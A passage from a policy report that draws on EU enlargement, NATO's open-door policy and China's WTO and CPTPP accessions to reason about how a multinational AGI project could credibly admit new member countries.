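Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, point out that an organisation that hardly needs an applicant can easily threaten to exclude it, but for the same reason the applicant may doubt that it will ever be let in. They add that clear conditions help, because vague ones lead governments to delay or to attempt the wrong reforms.

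### The countries that joined in 2004

Eight of the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 had been communist. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that these countries and their neighbours adopted few EU rules before the EU offered them membership, and that its conditions became the main reason for change afterwards. The EU showed that its threat to exclude countries was credible when it left Slovakia out of the first round of negotiations in 1997 because of Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's authoritarian rule. Voters removed him from power the next year, talks opened in 2000, and Slovakia joined with the others.

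Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004. The EU's conditions had a strong effect on democracy where the EU offered membership, but lesser rewards such as partnership did not work reliably. But the EU chose which countries received the offer, and voters in many of them already wanted democracy and a "return to Europe". The offer itself may therefore have had a smaller effect than the comparison suggests.

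### Turkey and North Macedonia

Turkey became an official candidate in 1999 and passed reforms that earned it accession talks in 2005. The EU declared those talks "open-ended" and allowed for permanent exceptions to Turkey's rights as a member. Austria and France announced referendums on its entry. Between 55% and 59% of people surveyed in the EU opposed Turkish membership from 2005 to 2010, and most did so whether or not Turkey met the conditions. By 2017, talks on about half of the negotiating chapters had stalled, mostly because of vetoes by Cyprus and France.

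Turkey's democratic record worsened as its prospects of membership faded, as the model predicts. But the domestic political effects of reform also changed. The governing party, the AKP, at first wanted reforms that weakened the old secular establishment. Once the party was secure, the same reforms would have limited its own power. Turkey's history therefore can't show how much of the reversal came from the EU's loss of credibility. The negotiations have been stalled since 2018, and the Commission saw a further decline in democracy and basic rights over the past year, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel.

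Macedonia applied in 2004 and became a candidate in 2005. The Commission repeatedly recommended opening negotiations, but Greece blocked them from 2009 because it objected to the country's name, which is also the name of a Greek region. Macedonia's adoption of EU rules slowed after 2010. It picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a new dialogue seemed likely to settle the dispute, then slowed again. This is some of the better evidence for the model because the same government was in office while the country's chances of membership rose and fell.

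The country then changed its name to North Macedonia in February 2019, as Greece had asked. That October, France blocked the start of negotiations. The EU approved them in March 2020, but Bulgaria vetoed the next step that November over questions of history and language. A 2022 compromise requires North Macedonia to add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. It had not done so by November 2026, according to Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement*.

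North Macedonia did benefit from its name change, which removed Greece's objection to its NATO membership. But it had made a large, nearly irreversible concession for progress towards the EU, and then met two more vetoes. Its politicians now have to persuade voters to accept another painful change in return for a similar promise. Other candidates can also see what happened and lower their own estimates of *p*.

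Smaller rewards have worked when governments could get them soon. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia when the start of its membership negotiations depended on the arrest of General Ante Gotovina. Serbia entered a dialogue with Kosovo after the EU made clear in 2011 that Serbia's membership bid would otherwise go no further, and it soon received the Commission's recommendation for candidate status. Both governments faced angry voters, but they could expect the reward while still in office.

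### After the reward is paid

Compliance with the rules of the single market mostly did not weaken after entry, although the model predicts that it will once the EU can no longer withhold membership. From 2008 to 2015, most of the new members received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. New members that had set up specialised offices before entry to apply EU rules complied better than those that had not, so some effects of the conditions lasted after countries had gained membership. The Commission can also take a government to the EU's court, which can impose fines.

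The prediction was more accurate for democracy. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 weakened the checks on their power. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the other members to suspend a state's voting rights, but they must first agree unanimously that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. Hungary and Poland each promised to protect the other. When the EU's court ruled against Hungary for forcing judges into early retirement, the government complied by compensating many of them instead of reinstating them, and so kept much of what it had gained.

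Voters removed Poland's government in 2023 and Hungary's in 2026. Before losing office, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, used his veto to hold up Ukraine's accession, and Moldova's with it because the EU had linked the two. Hungary had itself joined under the EU's conditions, and as a member it could stop others from joining. European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026) cites Hungary's vetoes as a reason France, Germany and the Netherlands worry about rapid enlargement.

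### The template for staged accession

Emerson and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels and the European Policy Centre in Belgrade proposed that countries join the EU in four stages instead of all at once. The Commission would score each chapter from 0 (no EU rules in force) to 5 (as good as a normal member). A country's average scores would determine when it could advance.

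| Stage | Scores needed | Funding, compared with a member's | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Initial accession | Average of at least 3 in each cluster | 50% | Observes selected meetings |
| II. Intermediate accession | Average of at least 4 | 75% | Speaks but does not vote in the Council and Parliament; its citizens can take fixed-term EU jobs |
| III. New member state | Mainly 5 | 100% | EU citizenship, elected members of Parliament, and votes in the Council without a veto; no commissioner or judge |
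| IV. Conventional membership | All requirements met | 100% | Full rights, including the veto |

When the proposal appeared, the Western Balkan candidates received about 30% as much money per person as the newest members, so even the first stage would have brought them considerably more. A country in Stage III could help outvote others in the Council, where ministers adopt laws, but could not block a decision that required unanimity. This limit would be in the accession treaty, so it would have the same legal rank as the EU's founding treaties.

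If a country's scores fell well below the required level, the full members could reduce its funding and participation by majority vote. But they could not move it back from Stage III to Stage II, because the EU has no power to expel a member.

Early rewards can make up for an uncertain final one. In Tarvonia's second case, membership was worth 100, but Tarvonia saw only a 40% chance of getting it. Suppose the project instead delivers 30 of the 100 after one year, with a 90% chance, and the other 70 after five years, still with a 40% chance. The offer is now worth about 47, and Tarvonia accepts. But it might take the first reward and then stop, since the rest would then be worth only about 23. The project would therefore need Tarvonia to bear at least 17 of the 40 in costs before the first reward.

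The template would also reduce the number of unanimous decisions from dozens to one for each change of stage. This would end quarrels over single chapters, but a government with a grievance could still block a candidate at the next change of stage, so Bulgaria could still have stopped North Macedonia.

The step to Stage IV has a different weakness because it depends partly on the EU reforming its own decision-making. No new member could bring that about alone, and Emerson and colleagues wrote that they could not foresee when it would happen. They argue that Stage III would not be second-class because the Union should move away from vetoes anyway. That would be true if the older members gave up their vetoes, but if they kept them, Stage III could become a permanent lower tier. CEP and CEPS's *Model of Staged Accession to the EU*, a later summary, describes the limit on vetoes as temporary.

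The EU has since adopted a weaker version called gradual integration, which gives candidates some extra money and market access before they join. Emerson and Blockmans, who helped write the template, object in *How to Radically Simplify and Streamline the EU Enlargement Process* (2025) that gradual integration adds bureaucracy without directly advancing formal accession.

### Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine in late 2026

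Montenegro is closest to joining. It began negotiations in June 2012 and had provisionally closed 21 of the 33 chapters by 4 November 2026, when the Commission published its yearly report. The Commission thinks talks could finish in December, with a treaty in June 2027 and membership in 2028. Cotidianul's *Raportul anual privind extinderea UE* says that Croatia, an EU member, has presented a list of demands that mostly concern the wars of the 1990s, and that the treaty may restrict Montenegro's veto.

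Moldova and Ukraine have each opened four of the six clusters, and the Commission considers both ready to open the others. Moldova hopes to finish negotiating in early 2028 and Ukraine at the end of that year, but the Commission says Ukraine must speed up its reforms. The Commission no longer ties Moldova's progress to Ukraine's. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reported that the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said it was too early to say when Ukraine could join.

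Several governments want to admit new members with fewer rights. In June 2026 Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg asked the EU to discuss temporary limits on newcomers' votes, according to the Ukrainian news site European Pravda. On 6 October the Commission presented its own ideas, which Fakti.bg's *How the EU wants to change the rules for Ukraines accession* describes in detail:

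- candidates would gain access to parts of the single market and some decision-making before entry
- accession treaties could contain safeguards lasting up to 15 years, with the loss of funds for backsliding and of votes for the most serious breaches
- new members could not block later entrants, or bring bilateral disputes into the EU, for a certain period
- Ukraine's farmers could receive less support and face limits on sales of sensitive products

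The Commission estimates that Ukraine would raise the EU's wheat production by 28% and its soybean and sunflower seed output by 150%, so the last idea addresses a real budget problem. Ukraine's agriculture minister rejects any permanent restriction. Kos herself says that the EU should not have several levels of membership, but a member with fewer rights for 15 years would be on a lower level during that time. The Commission has left the details to the member governments.

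The EU is also discussing partial membership. Babel cites a February Politico report on a plan that could make Ukraine a partial member as early as 2027. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, later proposed "associate membership", which would let Ukraine attend Council meetings and bring it under the EU's mutual defence clause. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, suggested the same title for Canada. The Armenian news site Mitk reports that the Canadian government sees associate membership as an opportunity, while the Ukrainian government sees it as a refusal. Canada cannot become a full member because it is not a European state, so associate membership would bring it closer to the EU than it could otherwise get. Ukraine has already been promised full membership and fears losing it.

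### From EU candidates to an AGI project

The EU's experience supports setting all the conditions at the start and keeping unrelated disputes out of the admission vote. Under Forethought's rule, which admits a willing applicant unless two-thirds of the votes oppose it, Greece's objection to Macedonia's name would not have been enough to keep Macedonia out. An AGI project could also copy the Commission's idea that new members should not block later ones.

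The founders of an AGI project would find it harder to spread accession over many years, as the EU does. Montenegro will have waited about 16 years from the start of negotiations if it joins in 2028, and an AGI project might finish its work in far less time. In the first case, Tarvonia trusts the project and values its offer at 62. If there is also a 15% chance each year that the project builds AGI and then drops the offer because it no longer needs Tarvonia, the chance that the offer survives for five years is 0.85⁵, or 44%. This reduces the offer's value to about 27, and Tarvonia would refuse it. The project would have to deliver much of the reward within the first year or two, or demand sacrifices that Tarvonia could reverse.

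The EU was also much stronger than its applicants. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, the EU accounted for almost 75% of the Western Balkans' trade in 2016, while the region supplied about 1% of the EU's imports. China and Russia each accounted for around 5% of the region's trade, so neither could easily make a rival offer. An AGI project would have a similar advantage over Tarvonia but not over China, which could invite outsiders into its own project. The core would gain a great deal from China's entry, which makes a promise to admit China more believable and a threat to exclude it less believable.

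Backsliding would also be more dangerous in an AGI project. The EU could cut off money to Hungary and wait for voters to change the government. An AGI project could suspend payments and API access, but it could not safely wait for a change of government in a country that already held the model weights.

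## NATO's partnerships, action plans and open door

A country that reforms to join the European Union and never gets in has wasted its effort. A candidate for a military alliance also risks attack by a hostile neighbour while it waits. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) has grown from 12 members in 1949 to 32. Some candidates joined in less than a year, and one took two decades. NATO also consulted Russia, the main opponent of its growth, regularly but gave it no veto.

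### Three devices

Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty provides that the members "may, by unanimous agreement, invite any other European State" that can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. Japan could never qualify, however closely it cooperated with NATO, because it is not a European state. NATO calls this its open-door policy, but Article 10 does not entitle an applicant to join, or even to a vote on its application.

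According to The Economist, the treaty also sets no standard of democracy, so membership depends largely on political discretion, above all America's. In 1995 the members published a study that added expectations such as a working democracy, fair treatment of minorities and civilian control of the armed forces. According to NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10*, an invitation is followed by talks, a protocol that all the members sign, and ratification by each of them. Any member can therefore stop a candidate before or after the invitation.

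The Partnership for Peace, launched in January 1994, was open to former adversaries and neutral states. Each partner agreed on its own programme with NATO, on matters such as joint exercises and peacekeeping, and chose how closely and how quickly to cooperate. Partners had to take steps towards open defence budgets and civilian control of the military. In return, NATO promised to consult any active partner that saw a direct threat to its territory, independence or security, but did not promise to defend it. The US Congressional Research Service's *Partnership For Peace* predicted that relations with Russia would probably determine which partners became members.

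The Membership Action Plan, created in April 1999, is for states that want to join NATO. Each participant submits a yearly programme of political, military, financial, security and legal reforms, and NATO reviews its progress. According to its founding document, the plan sets no timetable for joining, does not guarantee membership and is not a list of criteria, so a state could complete every reform and still have no claim to an invitation.

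The table shows how the main candidates since the Cold War have fared.

| State | Invited to join the action plan | Invited to accession talks | Became a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, Hungary, Poland | Never | 1997 | 1999 |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 1999 | 2002 | 2004 |
| Albania | 1999 | 2008 | 2009 |
| Croatia | 2002 | 2008 | 2009 |
| Montenegro | 2009 | 2015 | 2017 |
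| North Macedonia | 1999 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Finland | Never | 2022 | 2023 |
| Sweden | Never | 2022 | 2024 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 2010 | No | No |
| Georgia, Ukraine | Never | No | No |

Eleven of the plan's 12 participants have become members. However, NATO mostly offered the plan to states it already intended to admit, so this record is weak evidence of the plan's effect. It does explain why governments came to treat the plan as a promise of membership. Bigg (2008), in *NATO*, noted that every participant up to then had joined or expected to join soon. Members that did not want to admit a country therefore had a reason to keep it out of the plan.

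### Central Europe

Poland, Hungary and Czechia saw the Partnership as a first step towards membership and worried that it might become a substitute. They joined NATO five years after the Partnership began. The prospect of membership probably encouraged some neighbours to settle old disputes. Hungary and Romania, for example, signed a treaty in 1996 that confirmed their border and protected minorities, though both governments also wanted to join the EU, so NATO membership was not their only incentive.

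The three Baltic states, all former Soviet republics, spent five years in the action plan. Russia objected to their entry but did not attack them. It was much weaker then than it later became, and after the attacks of September 2001 it was cooperating with the United States against terrorism. The danger to a candidate thus depends on the rival's strength and priorities at the time, as well as on how long the candidate waits.

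### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden joined the Partnership in 1994 and later sent troops on NATO-led missions in the Balkans and Afghanistan. By 2013 they had close ties with the alliance, according to Diploweb's *NATO'S 'Open Door' Faces North, Too*. But neither government applied, and for years only about a quarter of Finns supported membership.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine persuaded Finland and Sweden to seek NATO membership, just as it persuaded Denmark to join EU defence cooperation. The two countries applied on 18 May 2022 and completed their accession talks in one day, 4 July, because years of practical alignment had left little to negotiate. An AGI project could similarly let outsiders adopt its security rules and inspection methods before they decide whether to join.

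Alignment did not shorten ratification for Finland, which waited 321 days from application to entry, or for Sweden, which waited 659. Turkey accused both of sheltering Kurdish militants and objected to their limits on arms sales to Turkey. Sweden passed a stricter terrorism law and eased its limits. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's entry in January 2024, and within days the US government approved a $23 billion sale of fighter jets to Turkey. Hungary ratified last, three days after announcing it would buy four more fighter jets from Sweden. As in EU enlargement, members could use their vetoes to seek unrelated concessions, in Turkey's case even from another member, the US.

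Britain signed security declarations with Finland and Sweden a week before they applied to join NATO, and other members also offered assurances. Russia did not attack either country, but it is unclear how much the assurances mattered, because Russia's army was busy in Ukraine and both countries had capable forces.

### The Bucharest promise

At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, President George W. Bush wanted to give Georgia and Ukraine action plans. Germany and France opposed this, partly because Russia objected. In the compromise text, reproduced in Civil.ge's *What NATO Summit Declaration Says on Georgia*, the members agreed that the two countries "will become members of NATO" and named the action plan as their next step, but they gave no date and did not grant the plan. Georgia and Ukraine therefore got a firmer promise of membership than any action plan contains, but no way to make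 progress towards it.

Russia and Georgia went to war four months later. Russia then recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent and kept troops there. An inquiry commissioned by the EU concluded in 2009 that large-scale fighting began when Georgia shelled the South Ossetian capital, after a long period of tension and provocations. The promise may have given Russia a reason to act before Georgia joined, and it may have led Georgia's government to expect more Western help than it got. But the conflict over the two regions was much older than the promise.

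It is also hard to blame everything that happened to Ukraine on the 2008 Bucharest summit. Ukraine adopted a policy of non-alignment in 2010 and still had it when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. It made NATO membership a goal again in 2017 and asked to join in September 2022, seven months after the full-scale invasion began.

Although NATO insists that no outside country has a say in its enlargement decisions, Russia can in practice obstruct a candidate's accession by occupying part of its territory. Members promise to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all, so admitting a country at war could draw the others into the fighting.

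#### Ukraine in late 2026

NATO dropped the action plan as a requirement for Ukraine in 2023, and in 2024 its members called the country's path to membership irreversible. But NATO's *Relations with Ukraine* still says Ukraine will be invited only "when Allies agree and conditions are met". In the meantime, members provide 99% of Ukraine's military aid and have pledged €70 billion for 2026.

Membership has also become part of the peace talks. Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) reports that American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the Donbas in exchange for joining NATO. They have also discussed a guarantee modelled on the alliance's defence clause, but privately ruled out American troops or bases in Ukraine. President Zelensky said he had seen nothing in writing about who would defend his country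 or how.

Russia rejects NATO membership for Ukraine and, at talks in Abu Dhabi, demanded that Ukraine remove that goal from its constitution, according to Fakti.bg's *WSJ*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Entrevue's *NATO* reports that on 2 December NATO's foreign ministers could not agree on whether to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine. More than 18 years after NATO promised it membership, Ukraine has received a great deal of military aid, but no ally has a treaty duty to fight for it.

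#### Georgia in late 2026

Georgia has moved further from membership. NATO reduced some cooperation after Georgia's disputed 2024 elections but still works with the country's armed forces. The Messenger's *Georgia Sidelined From NATO Summit's Main Agenda for Second Year Running* (2026) reports that Georgia was left out of the core meetings of the July summit in Ankara. Its foreign minister attended a separate event in the city.

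Shalva Papuashvili, a leading politician in Georgia's ruling party, blames NATO. "We listened to empty promises, put ourselves at risk, and received nothing in return," he said, according to JAMnews' *Chair of Georgian Dream parliamentary faction on relations with NATO*. His party has a political interest in shifting the blame, since NATO's complaint is about how the party has governed. But Georgia did send troops on NATO missions, and when a promise brings no progress for years, politicians can easily use it against those who believed it.

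### Russia's place

Russia joined the Partnership in June 1994, and its troops served alongside NATO's as peacekeepers in Bosnia from 1996. On 27 May 1997 Russia and NATO signed the Founding Act, which set up a joint council for regular consultation and gave neither side a veto over the other's actions. NATO also declared that it had no plan to put nuclear weapons on new members' territory. It said it would not permanently station additional "substantial combat forces" there in the "current and foreseeable security environment".

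NATO's members usually agreed on a common position before meeting Russia in the council, so Russia could comment on decisions but rarely shape them. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo despite Russian opposition, and Russia suspended its participation in the council.

The NATO-Russia Council, which replaced the first council in 2002, gave Russia a seat equal to each member's. It made joint decisions by consensus on chosen subjects such as terrorism and arms control. Russia could block a joint decision, but NATO could still act alone, and the council gave Russia no way to stop new members from joining. When both sides wanted the same thing, the council produced useful work, such as training Afghan and Central Asian officers to fight the drug trade.

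Consultation also tended to break down in crises. NATO suspended formal meetings of the NATO-Russia Council for several months after the war in Georgia. It ended practical cooperation in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea, but kept political channels open. The council last met in January 2022, six weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Could a slower partnership have worked?

In *Not One Inch* (2021), the historian Mary Sarotte defends NATO's right to expand but criticises how it did so. She argues that the Partnership let states move towards membership gradually, without drawing a new line across Europe that left Ukraine on the wrong side. From late 1994 the Clinton administration instead pursued full membership for a few states, which gave them a strong guarantee but reduced the options for other states and for cooperation with Russia.

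The political scientist James Goldgeier shows how the Partnership's vagueness helped at first and did harm later. *Promises Made, Promises Broken?* (2016) describes how the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, presented the Partnership to President Boris Yeltsin in October 1993 as open to all. Yeltsin was delighted, because he understood it as an alternative to admitting some countries to NATO. Christopher mentioned only later in the conversation that membership was a long-term possibility. In a 2020 article, Goldgeier argues that American officials avoided a hard choice by convincing themselves that they could both enlarge NATO and keep a good relationship with Russia.

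Other scholars trace the breakdown mainly to Russian aims. Robert Person and Michael McFaul, in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022), argue that President Putin feared a successful democracy in Ukraine more than he feared NATO. They note that his hostility grew after democratic uprisings in neighbouring countries, while he reacted calmly to some rounds of enlargement. Finland's entry more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia, yet Russia moved troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine.

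Sarotte's supporters could answer that Ukraine mattered far more to Russia than Finland did, and that a weak country may tolerate a grievance for years before it can act. In December 2021 Russia demanded an end to enlargement and the withdrawal of NATO forces from states that had joined since 1997. These demands fit either explanation, because a government that resented enlargement and one that wanted control over its neighbours would both have made them.

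A slower partnership might well have preserved Yeltsin's cooperation for longer. It seems less likely to have satisfied a government that wanted to control Ukraine's choices, since no version of the Partnership offered that. Delay would also have left Poland and the Baltic states without a guarantee as Russia grew stronger, so their governments would have borne the risk that Russia would stop cooperating.

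### A candidate between promise and protection

Candidates for an AGI project could face a similar gap. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if Tarvonia joined the project, but could prevent this by sabotaging Tarvonia's data centre, at a loss of 30 to itself. If sabotage is certain to work, the rival gains from it when it thinks Tarvonia is more than 30% likely to join. An undated public promise that raised the rival's estimate from 10% to 50% would make sabotage worthwhile without protecting Tarvonia.

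A more credible promise would therefore encourage Tarvonia to comply, as it did with EU candidates, but would also give the rival more reason to act first. If the core's penalties for sabotage added 40 to the rival's losses, sabotage would benefit the rival only if the chance of entry were above 70%. Protection should start on the day of the promise. It could include help with cyber defence and replacements for any chips the rival cuts off.

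The core could also shorten the dangerous period by getting every member's approval before announcing the invitation. Parliaments rarely vote in secret, however, so this would work only if they had already authorized their governments to approve new entrants.

Early protection is risky for the core because a protected candidate might provoke the rival or delay its own reforms. The core could limit protection to two years and end it if inspectors found unapproved frontier training. It should not end protection or refuse entry merely because Tarvonia had been attacked. If a hacked data centre disqualified a candidate, the rival could keep Tarvonia out by hacking one of its data centres, much as Russia obstructs Ukraine's entry by occupying its land. The core should instead give Tarvonia time to repair the damage and pass another inspection.

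### A consultation seat for a rival

Russia's experience suggests that consultation can satisfy a rival on subjects where both sides want the same result. China and the core members might both want to prevent an accident or stop terrorists from obtaining a dangerous model. They could decide such matters by consensus, as the NATO-Russia Council of 2002 did. But if China feared that the project would give the United States military superiority, it would learn from advance notice only how much time it had before that happened.

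Limits on the core's conduct might reassure China more than a seat would. The Founding Act contained such limits, but NATO and Russia never agreed on what "substantial combat forces" meant. An AGI project could use a numerical threshold instead, for example by promising six months' notice before any training run above 10²⁸ FLOP. Inspectors could check compliance at declared sites. The promise would not settle who controlled the finished system, and the core would probably refuse to give China a veto over that.

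Russia itself also walked out of the first council, so rules that stop the core members from suspending consultation would not be enough to keep it going. Some safety reports could go to China automatically, whether or not its delegates attended.

The timing of the offer also matters. NATO signed the Founding Act six weeks before it invited its first new members from the former Soviet bloc, so the council looked like compensation for a decision already made. If the core consulted China before settling the founding treaty, China could influence the rules. It could also use the talks to delay the project, as American officials feared the Soviet Union would do with Intelsat.

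## China's entry into the WTO and its application to the CPTPP

If the core consults a rival too late, the rival can join only by accepting rules that others have written. China has tried to join this way twice in world trade. It entered the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001, fifteen years after its first request and on stricter terms than those for existing members. In September 2021 it applied to join the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement that now has 12 members. By early December 2026 the members had still not opened talks with China.

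### Fifteen years of negotiation

China began by asking to resume its place in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on which the WTO was later built. China had been an original party, but the Nationalist government withdrew in 1950, after losing the mainland and moving to Taiwan. According to the WTO's report on the talks, Beijing made its request on 10 July 1986, and a working party to examine it was created on 4 March 1987.

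An applicant to the WTO negotiates on two tracks. The working party, which any member may join, reviews the applicant's laws and drafts the terms of entry. Each interested member also bargains separately over tariffs and access for its own companies, as 37 members did with China. A concession to one of them benefited all members, because WTO members must normally give one another's goods the same treatment.

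Some of the delay arose because the GATT's rules were designed for market economies, and in 1986 Chinese officials still set many prices. Western governments also put the talks on hold after the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and the working party made little progress until 1992. China then hoped to become a founding member of the WTO in January 1995, but the members did not think it had offered enough. It applied to the new organisation on 7 December 1995. The WTO covered services and intellectual property as well as goods, so China now had to offer more than in 1986.

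The United States was the most important of the 37. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji brought a generous offer to Washington, but President Clinton turned it down, partly because he expected opposition in Congress. A month later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to the US government, and China broke off the talks. The two governments signed a deal on 15 November 1999. The EU followed in May 2000, and Mexico was the last to sign, in September 2001.

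The WTO's ministers approved China's terms of entry in Doha on 10 November 2001. The organisation's treaty lets two-thirds of the members admit a new one, but in practice they seek consensus, which gives each member some leverage over an applicant.

### Terms beyond the normal rules

The WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) sets out the terms of China's entry, many of them precise. China had to let all companies import and export almost any product within three years, end export subsidies on entry, and normally answer questions about its trade rules within 30 days. It also promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest. Three further terms gave the other members temporary special powers over China.

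| Term | What it allowed | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Transitional review | WTO bodies examined China's compliance | After eight yearly reviews and a final one in 2011 |
| Product-specific safeguard | A member could restrict a Chinese product if rapidly rising imports harmed its own producers | December 2013, after 12 years |
| Non-market-economy method | A member could ignore Chinese prices when it calculated antidumping duties | One clause expired in December 2016, after 15 years; governments disagree about the rest |

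The review replaced a stronger American threat, the loss of normal tariff treatment. Until China joined the WTO, the US government renewed that treatment one year at a time, and Congress could try to stop the renewal. A law of October 2000 made the treatment permanent once China was a member. The same law, in a section now in the U.S. Code (2000), made a yearly WTO review of China a US negotiating goal.

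The United States got its review, but it carried no penalties. The WTO's General Council could make recommendations to China, and the protocol left China's rights as a member unchanged. Members took the review seriously at first. According to the WTO's *Report of the Council for Trade in Goods on China's Transitional Review* (2002), the Council for Trade in Goods discussed it at four meetings before holding the first review in November 2002.

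The safeguard had more force. Under the ordinary rules, a member must show serious injury to its industry, and any restrictions must apply to imports from every country. Against China, it needed to show only material injury, a lower standard, and could restrict Chinese goods alone. President Obama used the safeguard in 2009 to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres. China challenged the tariff at the WTO and lost.

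The antidumping method probably mattered most to Chinese exporters. Antidumping duties are extra tariffs on goods exported below their normal value, usually the price at home. Suppose a Chinese factory sells a bicycle for $85 in China and $80 abroad. The gap is $5, so the importing country can charge a duty of about 6%. But if the factory cannot show that market conditions prevail in its industry, officials may use costs in another country instead of the Chinese price. If they calculate a normal value of $120 from those costs, the duty rises to 50%.

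#### The 2016 dispute

Section 15 of the protocol let importing members set Chinese prices aside in this way, but one of its clauses expired on 11 December 2016, 15 years after China's entry. China took this to mean that every member now had to use Chinese prices. The United States and the EU replied that the rest of the section was still in force. The section's opening words refer to a method "not based on a strict comparison" with Chinese prices, and another clause still calls for proof from producers that they work under market conditions.

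China filed complaints against both the day after the clause expired. In 2017 the EU replaced its list of non-market economies with a test for "significant distortions" that can apply to any country. China had its case against the EU suspended in 2019, reportedly after a draft ruling went against it, and let it lapse a year later. The WTO therefore never published a ruling on the question.

The protocol also let China end the special method early by proving it was a market economy, but each importing member judged this under its own national law. A member whose industries wanted protection had little reason to agree that China qualified.

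### What the conditions changed

China's average tariff fell from about 43% in 1992 to 15.3% in 2001 and 9.8% in 2010. A 2018 Chinese government white paper, which gives the last two figures, also reports that a legal clean-up after entry covered about 2,300 national laws and regulations and 190,000 local ones.

About five-sixths of that tariff cut came before China joined, when the members could still refuse to admit it. This fits the argument that conditions work best before the reward is given, but China's leaders had their own reasons to open the economy. Zhu wanted foreign competition to force state companies to become more efficient, so the conditions may have helped him against domestic opponents more than they changed his aims.

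Independent research supports the view that entry had real effects. The economist Loren Brandt and his colleagues found in 2017 that the tariff cuts made Chinese manufacturers more productive. In 2018, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, examined complaints against China at the WTO and found that China had almost always responded by opening its market at least somewhat.

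American officials see China's WTO accession as a failure. In 2022 the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, said that China had "retained and expanded" its state-led approach to trade (Taipei Times, 2022). Her office repeated the charge in its report for 2024, after 23 years of Chinese membership (USTR, 2025). USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still lists industrial plans, state-owned enterprises, technology transfer and subsidies among its specific concerns.

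The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025) describes vast subsidies that keep loss-making manufacturers in business. It adds that many countries, including emerging economies that China courts as partners, have raised barriers against the resulting surplus of goods. Their reaction is useful evidence because many of these governments would rather stay on good terms with China, whereas US agencies have a political interest in criticising it.

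China responds by criticizing the United States. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the commerce ministry published its own study of American compliance and urged Washington to drop its "reciprocal tariffs". American tariffs since 2018 give China grounds for complaint, and a WTO panel ruled against some of them in 2020, but American violations do not show that China has kept its promises.

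The two sides partly measure different things. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, argues that China's industrial plans violate the "spirit" of WTO rules, which is a weaker charge than breaking the rules. The legal scholar Mark Wu argued in 2016 that WTO law can deal with some of China's practices, but that its drafters did not foresee an economy in which the state, the Communist Party, banks and companies are so closely connected. On that view, China could obey every ruling and still disappoint the members that admitted it.

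In the working party's report, China promised not to influence the commercial decisions of state companies, directly or indirectly. But an outsider can hardly tell whether a bank lent money to a steelworks because it expected repayment or because a Communist Party official wanted the loan. In 2011, WTO judges also made complaints harder by ruling that majority state ownership does not by itself make a company part of the government under the subsidy rules.

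Tariffs were much easier to check, since a foreign exporter learns the rate when it pays. The promise to report subsidies fell in between. China did not submit its first report until 2006, so other members could see it was late, but they still depended on China for much of the information about its subsidies.

### Taiwan's entry three weeks later

Taiwan joined the WTO on 1 January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The WTO admits territories that run their own trade policy, so its members could let Taiwan in without deciding whether it was a state. Forethought's plan would similarly let Taiwan invest in the AGI project as "Chinese Taipei".

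The order and timing also helped. The GATT's members had agreed in 1992 that China should enter before Taiwan. Ministers in Doha approved China's terms on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day, a month before China became a member. China therefore got to go first but could not use a member's vote against Taiwan. Both have belonged to the WTO ever since, whereas in Intelsat one joined after the other left.

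### The Auckland Principles

Eleven countries signed the CPTPP in 2018, after the United States had left an earlier version of the agreement. Its rules go further than the WTO's on state-owned companies, labour rights and the movement of data across borders. Under the CPTPP Commission's *Accession Process of the CPTPP* (2019), any state or separate customs territory can apply, so Taiwan is eligible. (The Commission is the meeting of the members' ministers or their representatives.)

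An application to join the CPTPP goes to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's records. The Commission then decides whether to start the accession process. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *A New Approach to Managing CPTPP Accessions* quotes the rule that the Commission will decide "within a reasonable period", and notes that the rules leave ample room for interpretation. If the Commission agrees to start, a working group with representatives of every member negotiates the terms. The Commission requires consensus for both the group's final report and its own approval of the terms. The applicant and the members must then ratify the result.

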